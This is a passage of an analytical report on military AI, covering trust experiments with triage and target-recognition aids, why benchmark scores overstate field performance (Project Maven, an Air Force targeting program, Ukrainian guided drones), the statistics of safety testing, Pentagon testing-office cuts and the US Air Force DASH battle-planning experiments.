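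For soldiers, the average matters less than whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better, but to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The bird experts seem to have known when to overrule the AI, while the people reading hotel reviews did not. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, and most of the military tasks in this report are decisions.

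This result is worse than Meyer and Kuchar's best case, in which a weak partner adds nothing but does no harm. Losses mean people give the machine's output the wrong weight, by overruling it when it is right, following it when it is wrong, or both.

These results don't show that armies should take the person out. On average, the pairs in these experiments still did better than people working alone, which is the relevant comparison if law or policy requires a human decision. The experiments also scored average accuracy, which doesn't capture the benefit of a person who can stop a faulty weapon after its first mistake, Scharre's main reason for wanting a person involved. The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library's copy of the abstract, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. If the pattern still holds, there should now be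 more tasks where the AI outperforms the person and adding a person lowers the score.

### Whom a medic would trust with triage

Triage, or deciding which of many wounded people to treat first, often has no right answer, and experienced medics disagree about it. This makes it different from identifying a tank, which is either friendly or hostile even if nobody can tell in time. In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, investigates whether people will delegate triage decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. In 2022, DARPA planned to show triage professionals the decisions of an AI aligned to human decision-makers, a baseline AI and a human colleague, without telling them which was which, and ask them to which they would delegate (DARPA, 2022).

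British medics joined in October 2025, in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. They included members of 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, describes the procedure. Researchers first used desktop scenarios, and then virtual reality, to measure whether each participant would treat a victim before an injured attacker, how much weight they gave to a patient's likely length and quality of life, and whether they would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them. Participants reviewed the lead medic's decisions and chose whether they would trust it enough to delegate, learning only afterwards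 that it was an AI.

Dstl has published the design of the British trial but not its results. In its account, published in March 2026, five months after the trial, Dstl says of the findings only that they will inform further research on human-AI teaming.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 military medical staff from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics. Each rated their trust in decision-makers that were closely aligned with them, misaligned, or not adjusted at all. Trust rose with alignment, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. When participants had to choose between an aligned AI and the baseline, those willing to delegate chose the aligned one 85% of the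 time. The two results are compatible because a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), also about triage, reaches the conclusion in its title.

This kind of trust differs from calibrated trust. A medic who always treats comrades first will tend to trust an AI that does the same, and will have little reason to question its choices. The wounded from other units would wait longer whether the medic or the AI decided. Since the scenarios have no correct answer, the experiments can't show whether the AI that medics prefer saves more lives. An AI aligned with the medic is also less independent, which makes it less useful as a second opinion.

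Hiding the AI's identity made sense if the aim was to isolate the effect of shared priorities, because some participants might have rejected any machine. But a medic in the field will know that the decisions come from software. The British results, when they appear, will therefore be better evidence of whose judgment medics trust than of their willingness to rely on an AI.

### Explanations, reliability displays and practice

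Explanations are often proposed as a way to correct poor reliance on machines, but the evidence for them is disappointing. Dzindolet's student participants trusted the aid more when they knew why it might fail, whether or not it deserved their trust. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from a pilot study for In the Moment. In the study, 263 civilians with no medical training saw simulated triage decisions by an AI. One group saw an explanation with each decision, another could open it with a button, and a third got none.

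Participants' trust depended more on whether the AI agreed with them than on whether it explained itself. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. The odds were 0.64 times as great without explanations as with them, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if explanations had no effect. Explanations raised trust most among people who already agreed with the AI, and Smith and colleagues conclude that they reinforce trust more than they create it. When a soldier is about to approve a wrong target that the machine also chose, an explanation could therefore make matters worse by reinforcing the soldier's trust in the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

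Explanations also take time to read. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026), co-written by an employee of a US Army research centre, argues that explanations that people must study away from the task are poorly suited to urgent physical work. A paragraph of reasoning may help an analyst who has twenty minutes to choose a target, but it is no use to someone running across a road.

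There is better evidence for telling people how reliable the machine is, especially when the information is specific to the situation. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) studied 60 simulated command teams, each made up of one person and two software agents. It focused on systematic failures, where the software tends to go wrong under particular conditions. Operators who knew when they could trust the agent made better decisions. Knowing when an aid fails is more useful than knowing its average reliability, because a soldier who knows only that it is 85% reliable has to be a little suspicious all the time. One who knows that it fails in heavy rain can rely on it in dry weather and check more carefully when it rains heavily.

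Improving a machine's display seems to help people more than giving them feedback about their trust in it. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a more transparent aid helped people use its advice accurately. Feedback on whether they were trusting it too much or too little didn't help, either alone or combined with the transparency. This may be because someone told that they trust the aid too much still doesn't know which piece of advice to reject.

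Practice can help if the machine sometimes fails during it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Practice with an aid that works perfectly would presumably make people check less. But instructors can also include too many failures, since students Dzindolet tested turned against reliable aids after seeing them err. Ideally, failures in training would be of the same kinds as those in the field and about as common, but someone would have to know what failures occur in the field.

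On this evidence, an army with limited money should spend it first on finding out where its aids fail and telling soldiers, then on training that includes those failures. Explanations rank third, well behind the other two, for anyone under time pressure. No experiment here compared all three directly, so the ranking could change.

### Students at screens and soldiers under fire

Military experience changes how people approach these tasks. In *Leading the Convoy*, a military and a civilian sample went through the same simulation, experienced it differently and made different decisions. This is a problem for the field because it relies heavily on students and the public as participants. It is unclear how the results would differ for soldiers, who might be better at spotting a machine's mistakes or more used to following a system's instructions.

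The rewards in an experiment can also create the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that their participants paid attention only to how often an alarm went off and seemed indifferent to the automation's other behaviour. They suspected that this was because their experiment had a simple reward structure and no explicit penalty for trusting the machine. A soldier who trusts a bad aid may face very serious consequences.

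Time pressure in the laboratory is also mild. In the game behind *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players had 30 seconds for each decision and took advice from one AI for attack and another for defence. The researchers afterwards asked whether 30 seconds was too short, but an infantryman who meets an armed stranger in a doorway has far less time.

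Threats are also far more common in most experiments than in most real operations. In an hour-long session, a researcher can't show participants 49 friends for every enemy and still collect enough responses to enemies to analyse. But someone who has seen no enemies for three weeks may treat an alert quite differently from someone who has just seen ten enemies. Researchers can also tell participants the right answer after each trial, whereas a gunner may never learn whose vehicle was hit.

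Using live ammunition and serving personnel solves only some of these problems. The 12 soldiers in the dark goggles had real rifles, but nobody was shooting at them. Fear could make soldiers stick to a machine's answer or ignore the screen, and no ethical experiment can put people in enough danger to find out.

These experiments differ from combat most in who gets hurt. A student loses points both for missing an enemy and for shooting someone on their own side, so the same person bears both errors and can weigh one against the other, which is rarely true in combat. Experiments can measure how well people use an imperfect machine when the stakes are equal, but they can't establish how much risk a frightened soldier will accept to avoid shooting a stranger who might be on the same side.

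## Why benchmark scores and field performance differ

Soldiers use an aid best when they know where it fails. To find those failures, engineers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases on which they score a system. A recognition program can score very well on a benchmark and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert in the field, even if the engineers ran the test correctly.

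### What a recognition score measures

A program that looks for tanks in drone pictures draws a box around each one it finds and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers have already marked the real tanks by hand, and count a detection as correct if its box overlaps a marked one by enough. Precision is the share of the program's detections that are correct. Recall, which the air-defence example called the hit rate, is the share of the real tanks that the program finds.

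Both figures change with the threshold, so benchmarks often combine them into average precision. Suppose a picture contains three tanks, and the program makes five detections. From most to least confident, they are a tank, another tank, a shed, the third tank and a truck. Precision is 100% at the first and second tanks and 75% at the third, because one of the four detections so far is wrong. The average of the three is about 92%. The truck doesn't affect the average, because it comes after the last tank. A fourth tank that the program never found would count as zero and lower the average to 69%.

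A weapon or a display runs at one threshold, though, and two programs with the same average precision can behave very differently at that threshold. Average precision also depends only on the order of the confidences, not on whether they are realistic. A program would get the same score whether it gave those five detections confidences from 0.99 down to 0.95 or from 0.9 down to 0.1, although in the first case it would label the shed a tank with at least 0.95 confidence.

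The labels also limit what a score can mean. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that studies satellite imagery, adds that labels this detailed are hard to obtain and keep current. In Ukraine, both armies use T-72s, so even perfect labels of tank type would not show which side a tank belongs to.

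### When targets are rarer than in the test

Test sets usually contain plenty of targets, because engineers need many examples to measure recall. Suppose half of the 1,000 vehicles in a test set are tanks, and a program flags 90% of the tanks and 5% of the other vehicles. In this example, only 10 in 1,000 vehicles in the field are tanks. In the last row of the table, snow has also cut recall to 60% and doubled the false-alarm rate.

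| Setting | Tanks per 1,000 vehicles | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 90% |
| Field, same conditions | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 90% |
| Field, in snow | 10 | 6 | about 99 | 6% | 60% |

Only the base rate changes between the first row and the second, with the same effect as in the air-defence example. Overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to about 95%, because nearly everything is a truck and the program is right about most trucks. A seller could therefore advertise a higher accuracy for the setting in which five out of six alerts are wrong.

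Real ratios can be far more lopsided. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. If a system had classified each sortie once and mistaken 1 in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and at most nine correct ones. The batteries had deployed expecting heavy missile attacks, and the same error rate would have mattered much less under those conditions.

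An army can estimate on paper how the rarity of targets will affect a recognition program's precision if it knows the program's recall, its false-alarm rate and roughly how common targets will be. The precision score from a test is not enough on its own, so anyone buying such a program should also ask for the false-alarm rate and the mix of vehicles in the test.

### When the pictures change

That correction is impossible when recall and the false-alarm rate have also changed by an unknown amount. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Brookings quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample of data used to build and check a system.

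Field conditions affect detection in different ways. Camouflage makes targets harder to recognize, so it mostly lowers recall, the share of real targets the system detects. Snow and fog can also lower recall and make harmless objects harder to rule out. A new sensor angle changes the outline of every object in the image.

Decoys are harder to deal with, because a higher threshold may not help. If an enemy sets out 10 decoys beside 10 tanks, and the decoys fool the program as often as real tanks trigger it, precision cannot rise above 50% even if the program makes no other mistakes. A strike on a decoy usually hurts nobody on the attacker's side, but it uses up a weapon, and soldiers may then advance believing that a real tank has been destroyed.

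Jamming can cut a drone's radio link or satellite navigation signal without affecting the pictures its camera takes. It can also blind the sensors, and according to the U.S. Army's *UAS sensor protection key initiative for Army's C5ISR Center*, a drone whose sensors the enemy has jammed or destroyed can no longer operate. A benchmark made of stored pictures can't measure any of these failures because it contains only pictures that were successfully received.

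One partial remedy relies on robots being expendable. According to Brookings, Larry Lewis, who studied the Patriot incidents for the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that an uncrewed machine can wait or move closer for a better look instead of firing quickly in self-defence. This puts the machine at greater risk but makes it less likely to mistake friendly forces or civilians for enemies. It works less well when the machine is protecting soldiers, because waiting endangers them too.

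### The Air Force program that was wrong with confidence

The best-known documented case of distribution shift in a military recognition program dates from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* relays an account by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

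The program's confidence in its answers was 90%, but only 25% of them were correct. People often mistake the 90% for a test score and retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test. He blamed the training data, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which change lowered accuracy. One general's rough figure, given without the number of images behind it, is also weak evidence of how well such programs usually perform. The test does establish that a program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply. Under these conditions, an operator who sees ten detections, each marked 90%, will expect one error and get seven or eight. The reliability displays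 that helped people in the laboratory would make things worse here, unless the displayed figure came from testing under the new conditions rather than from the program itself.

More training data would help, but armies struggle to get it. Defense One points out that pictures of pedestrians from every angle are much easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. These can add new angles and weather, but a program may then learn quirks of the generator that real images don't have.

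### Project Maven, from Somalia to 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an account of its first deployment from Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven. In Somalia, the software assessed each video frame separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also flagged far too much. The special operators decided it was useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare.

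Scores for single pictures can hide how often false alarms interrupt users. At 30 frames a second, a program with only a 1% chance of a false alarm per frame would show at least one wrong box in about a quarter of all seconds, if errors in successive frames were independent. In practice, errors often come in runs, so the interruptions would be fewer but longer. Users only began to accept the software after a Maven contractor sat with them and adjusted it. In one tense live operation, it spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom nobody had seen.

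A correct detection can still lead to a disastrous strike. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, identifies the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. The detection would count as a success on a benchmark because there was a vehicle, but the commander could not have learned who was inside from any vehicle recall score.

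Shabibi also analysed US strikes in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm there, and reports that harm increased after its introduction. This analysis is useful for checking claims that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons, and the number of strikes that used the software remains classified.

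Maven had its first test in a large conventional war in Ukraine. The software struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. A wrecked tank is an awkward case for a benchmark because it is still shaped like a tank but is no longer a threat. The review also says the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

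Choosing winners from so many entries can inflate their scores even if conditions never change. Suppose all 1,500 were equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and each was tested on 100 pictures. The top two dozen would average about 81% through luck alone, then go back to 70% in the field. Testing the winners again on fresh pictures easily removes this error, but solving the problem of snow requires someone to photograph tanks in snow.

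In the most widely quoted comparison of Maven with people, Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. These percentages don't account for false alarms, so a program that finds 60% of tanks and never flags a tractor might be more useful than an analyst who finds 84% and flags many tractors.

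Benchmark scores also leave out how much imagery analysts and software can each examine. If analysts find 84% of the tanks in the pictures they examine but have time for only a tenth of the pictures, they will find about 8% of all the tanks, while software that covers everything at 60% recall will find 60%. For a platoon about to drive into a valley, a mediocre search of the whole valley is probably better than an excellent search of one corner. The analysts could then spend their time checking what the software flagged, where their skill would help most. Pierson makes the general case for this division of labour, arguing that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year.

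No newer public comparison has appeared for either Maven or the Air Force program, though both kinds of system have surely changed. Pierson describes models that outperform people working without them and calls the technology mature. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, lists models that "meet or exceed" human detection among the objectives the program has helped with. Neither claim can replace a measured result reported with its test conditions.

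The failures Manson describes still have physical causes. When the Pentagon tried to use Maven algorithms on small drone boats to identify Chinese ships, ocean spray on the lens could make the software lose the vessel it was tracking. People involved told Manson that they would accept more risk at sea, where a weapon that misses hits water, than in a city. That is a sensible reason for different risk thresholds, but the crew of a friendly ship nearby would still be in danger.

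### Aided target recognition at Yuma

The US Army's aided target recognition programme uses AI to point out possible targets to soldiers. Earlier research concentrated on ground vehicles. In August 2025 the Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* described moving the software onto small drones that soldiers would not have to steer by hand. The aim is partly to relieve soldiers of flying, since someone absorbed in flying a drone can do little in a firefight.

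In 2026 the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, worked with an operational unit to adapt the recognition software for new missions and refined it using soldiers' feedback. Engineers are now combining it with software that lets drones work as a team, to see how well it performs across groups of drones. ExecutiveGov reports that the next step is a live flight test with the Army's Aviation and Missile Center at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains its models on targets filmed in a range of environments so that the models can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. ExecutiveGov gives no accuracy figures.

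Testing with a real unit is better than testing on stored pictures, because soldiers use equipment in ways engineers don't expect. But if the same unit's feedback shaped the software, its next test will make the software look better than it is. Testing with a different unit would give a fairer result. A flight test in the Arizona desert will also provide little evidence of how the software performs in a wet forest in Lithuania.

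Drones that run the same model can also make the same mistakes, like the air-defence batteries that shared a software flaw. The Army could measure this at Yuma by recording how often each drone is wrong and how often they are wrong together.

Better cameras can also cause trouble at first. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* describes a compact telescope, under development in January 2026, that should give recognition software much sharper pictures at long range. Sharper pictures should help, but they differ from the ones the software was trained on, and a change of sensor contributed to the failure of the Air Force program.

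### Guided drones in Ukraine

Terminal guidance is software that keeps a drone on its target for the last part of the flight. An operator picks the target on a video feed, and the software follows it if jamming cuts the link. This could also make operators safer if it lets them work from further away. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming without AI, because there is no radio signal to jam.

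There is no known independent count of how often AI-guided drones in Ukraine hit the targets their operators chose. Manufacturers' figures are hard to compare because each company can choose which launches to count. Suppose units launch 100 guided drones, 60 get close enough for the operator to select a target, and 40 hit. The maker can truthfully advertise a success rate of 67% (40 of 60). If 20 out of 100 unguided drones also hit, guidance appears to have more than tripled the hit rate, but per launch it has only doubled it, from 20% to 40%. Even the per-launch comparison would overstate the benefit of guidance if the best pilots got the new drones first. Hits also don't always destroy the target, and some will be on the wrong vehicle.

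Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for an article about AI targeting said it always leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one, Aero Center, said this protects civilians. The companies were describing their own products, and their claim covers only the moment when the operator decides to strike. If the link then fails and the software's lock shifts from an enemy truck to an ambulance beside it, the operator can no longer call off the strike. An independent test would need to count these shifts to the wrong target separately from ordinary misses, because a drone that hits an empty field harms nobody.

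### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Suppose an army wants to show that a program mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record by setting that chance to 5%:

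**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To get the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises that number to about 4,700.

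An impressive demonstration of thirty runs without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. A program that fails one time in twenty would pass such a demonstration 21% of the time.

Independent trials are hard to get. Three thousand frames of drone video last 100 seconds and may show one truck on one sunny afternoon, which is closer to one trial than to 3,000. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Testing a system without failures in clear weather doesn't show how often it will fail in snow, so an army that wants the same assurance for clear weather, snow, fog, camouflage and jamming needs about 3,000 trials for each, or 15,000 in all.

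A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not very strict, since it would still mean 41 mistakes over the 41,000 sorties in the Iraq example. To show that a system would probably make no more than one, testers would need about 123,000 trials without a mistake. Nobody is going to fly that many, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, which is only useful if it closely resembles real conditions. Testers can use the flights they can afford to check the simulation, especially in conditions where it predicts problems.

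Software updates make the problem worse. Pierson complains that the Pentagon's approval process freezes models while adversaries change their equipment and camouflage, and wants models to learn continuously. Frozen models do become outdated, but strictly speaking, 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. An update that teaches a program to recognise new camouflage could also make it worse at recognising friendly trucks. Running each new version on a large store of old cases would catch many such faults overnight. Soldiers would be the first to discover the others unless each important update also went through some new field trials.

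People also make mistakes, yet armies don't require recruits to complete 3,000 error-free trials before arming them. Pierson says intelligence agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. This is partly justified because, as Scharre points out, identical machines share flaws.

### Who does the testing

Developmental testing, one of the Pentagon's two kinds of testing, takes place while engineers are still building a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers it for AI. The office responsible acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the tools are still emerging.

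Operational testing checks whether a weapon works in realistic conditions before troops depend on it. In 1983, Congress created an independent office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose approval every major weapon needs before full production. By the end of fiscal 2024, the office had finished handling comments on a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and expected to publish it by early fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. The office published its yearly survey of weapons testing, the *FY 2025 Annual Report*, in March 2026.

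By then the office was much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Sources differ on how many civilians it had before. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82, while CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* gives 118. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office counted 126 civilian posts and found that the office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025. Its oversight list shrank by only about a third, from 265 programmes to 173.

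Hegseth called much of the work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order also ended contractor support, including from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had supplied much of the technical expertise. Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during the first Trump administration, said about 30 people could not do the job. The number of clean trials needed supports his view where AI is concerned, because people have to design those trials, decide which ones are really independent, and repeat the work after an update.

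The office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets is also understaffed, with three of its 10 posts filled as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

In August 2026 DOT&E took its reports off its public website. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since a list of the conditions in which a recognition program fails also shows how to fool it. But many of the reports had been public for years, and POGO, a watchdog group, has posted its own copies. The site now requires the identity card that the department issues to its own people, so soldiers can still read the originals. Most outside engineers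 can't, though they might notice flaws such as 3,000 trials all run on one sunny afternoon.

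## What command-post trials report about AI-generated plans

Trials of planning software have mostly measured how quickly it produces plans and whether evaluators think the plans could work. Engineers can score a recognition program against pictures in which someone has already marked the tanks, but nobody knows the right answer for a battle plan beforehand, and the enemy will react to the plan.

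A course of action is a military plan that sets out which units do what, when and where. To write one, software needs to know what the commander wants to achieve (the "commander's intent"), which forces are available and what they can do. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), people and software in a 2025 US Air Force experiment both received about 20 pages of such material, ranging from broad guidance to spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The software then looks for combinations that fit. For example, a bomber might be able to reach its target by several routes, each needing different support, such as refuelling aircraft or an attack on nearby air defences.

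*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a planning tool from the US Army Research Laboratory that uses a language model. The tool adds excerpts from military doctrine to the model's instructions, takes mission information as text and images, and returns a first set of plans within seconds. The commander can approve a plan or tell the program what to change.

Staff officers can catch a mistake when they prepare the data, choose from the list of plans or edit the plan they chose. The commander can then reject the plan. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the same laboratory, describe two further checks in US Army practice. In a confirmation briefing, subordinate commanders explain the mission in their own words, and in a back briefing they go through their routes, timings and risks. The Army uses these briefings to clear up misunderstandings between people. The briefings can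 also catch software errors, because they bring in people who know their own units and may have had no part in writing the plan.

### The DASH experiments

The best-documented trials of such software are three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Each lasted about two weeks. The operators were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. They first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools. Software teams watched them, wrote a program to help with one kind of decision, and adjusted it as the operators tried it. The operators then faced similar scenarios with the program's help.

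The Air Force divides battle management into 13 decisions, each feeding the next, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each DASH experiment tested one of them.

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What can and should be done about a contact, from attack to rescue | Which weapon to use on a target | Which full course of action to follow |
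| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 Air Force team | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team |
| Operators | American, Canadian | American | American, Canadian, British |
| Reported speed | Decisions 7 times as fast | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| Reported quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors on a par with people's | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

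*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in DASH 1 the average decision took a seventh of the time when crews had the software. The programs also generated three times as many valid solutions. The sevenfold figure is the most useful of the speed results because it covers the person and the machine together. But the crews used the software second, after a similar scenario without it, so practice may account for some of the gain. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by bringing in fresh crews and giving half of them the software first.

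The DASH 2 figures are much larger and harder to interpret. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the software made recommendations 16 times as fast as people, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters in September 2025 that it had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. By that account the software finished its list 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast per plan, which is the figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). All these figures measure how quickly the software produces options, not how soon a crew has an option it has checked.

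Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, and reading them all in that hour would leave about 0.6 seconds for each. The programs ranked their options, so operators would in practice look at only the top few. The share of sound options among those few therefore matters far more to the crew than the share among all 300.

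Claude also said some of the machine plans were not viable, giving the example of software that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trials, said some of the inaccurate decisions occurred because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. A battle manager would have considered the weather without being told, he said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*.

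A long list of plans gives little protection against this kind of error. If each of ten plans had an independent 70% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten would fail would be about 6 in a million. But if the software doesn't account for clouds and the best-ranked weapons all use infrared, all ten plans can fail for the same reason. The 70% figure comes from one company's DASH 2 program. Ohlund said a single fix to its algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations to more than 90%, but that figure is an estimate, not a result from a second run.

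### The best machine against the typical person

The most quoted figures come from DASH 3. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the machines produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods did, and that 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI.

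The comparison is between the best of several programs and typical human performance. A fair test would compare the best program with the best crew, or the average program with the average crew, but the Air Force has published neither. An army that plans to buy only the best program can reasonably ignore the others, but it should retest that program on new problems, because some of its lead may be luck.

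Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the companies could not use classified networks, the operators also had to work with unfamiliar, unclassified data. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure. The company behind the 97% had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, someone would have to keep redoing that work as the data changed.

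These conditions make 48% a poor estimate of how well battle managers do their usual jobs. But they are realistic in one respect, because a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and too much to read. DASH 3 is reasonable evidence that software handles a lot of new technical detail better than battle managers do, provided someone has cleaned the data first.

A viability score also doesn't measure how many bad plans reach a unit, because staff reject some of them. Suppose reviewers examine 100 plans from each source. If 52 of the human plans are bad and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, about 5 get through. If 3 of the best machine's plans are bad and reviewers catch none because the flaws are subtle, all 3 get through. If 30 of a weaker machine's plans are bad and reviewers catch half, 15 get through. On these assumptions, units would receive fewer bad plans from the best machine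 than from human planners, even with a review that caught none of its errors. They would receive three times as many from the weaker machine as from human planners. A lot therefore depends on whether the best machine would still score 97% outside Las Vegas.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense. It has not said who the judges were, what criteria they used, how many plans they scored, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The last point could matter a good deal, because software may lay out a plan more neatly than a tired crew, and judges may mistake neatness for quality. The result would be more credible if officers from outside the programme scored plans in an identical format.

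The published results also don't include any plan that someone carried out against an opponent to see who won. The scenarios contained simulated enemies, but the scores apply to the options rather than to the results of carrying them out. A feasible plan can still fail because the enemy is stronger than the planners think. Madison and colleagues cite the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, where the British plan underestimated the Argentine defenders. The British won but suffered heavy losses, including the death of their battalion commander. Judges with the same intelligence reports as the planners could well have approved that plan.

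Goecks tested COA-GPT in simulated combat, using a military version of the strategy game StarCraft II, and compared it with an expert human player and with programs that learn by trial and error. A game can show whether a plan works against an opponent, but only against one that follows the game's rules about weapons, terrain and morale.

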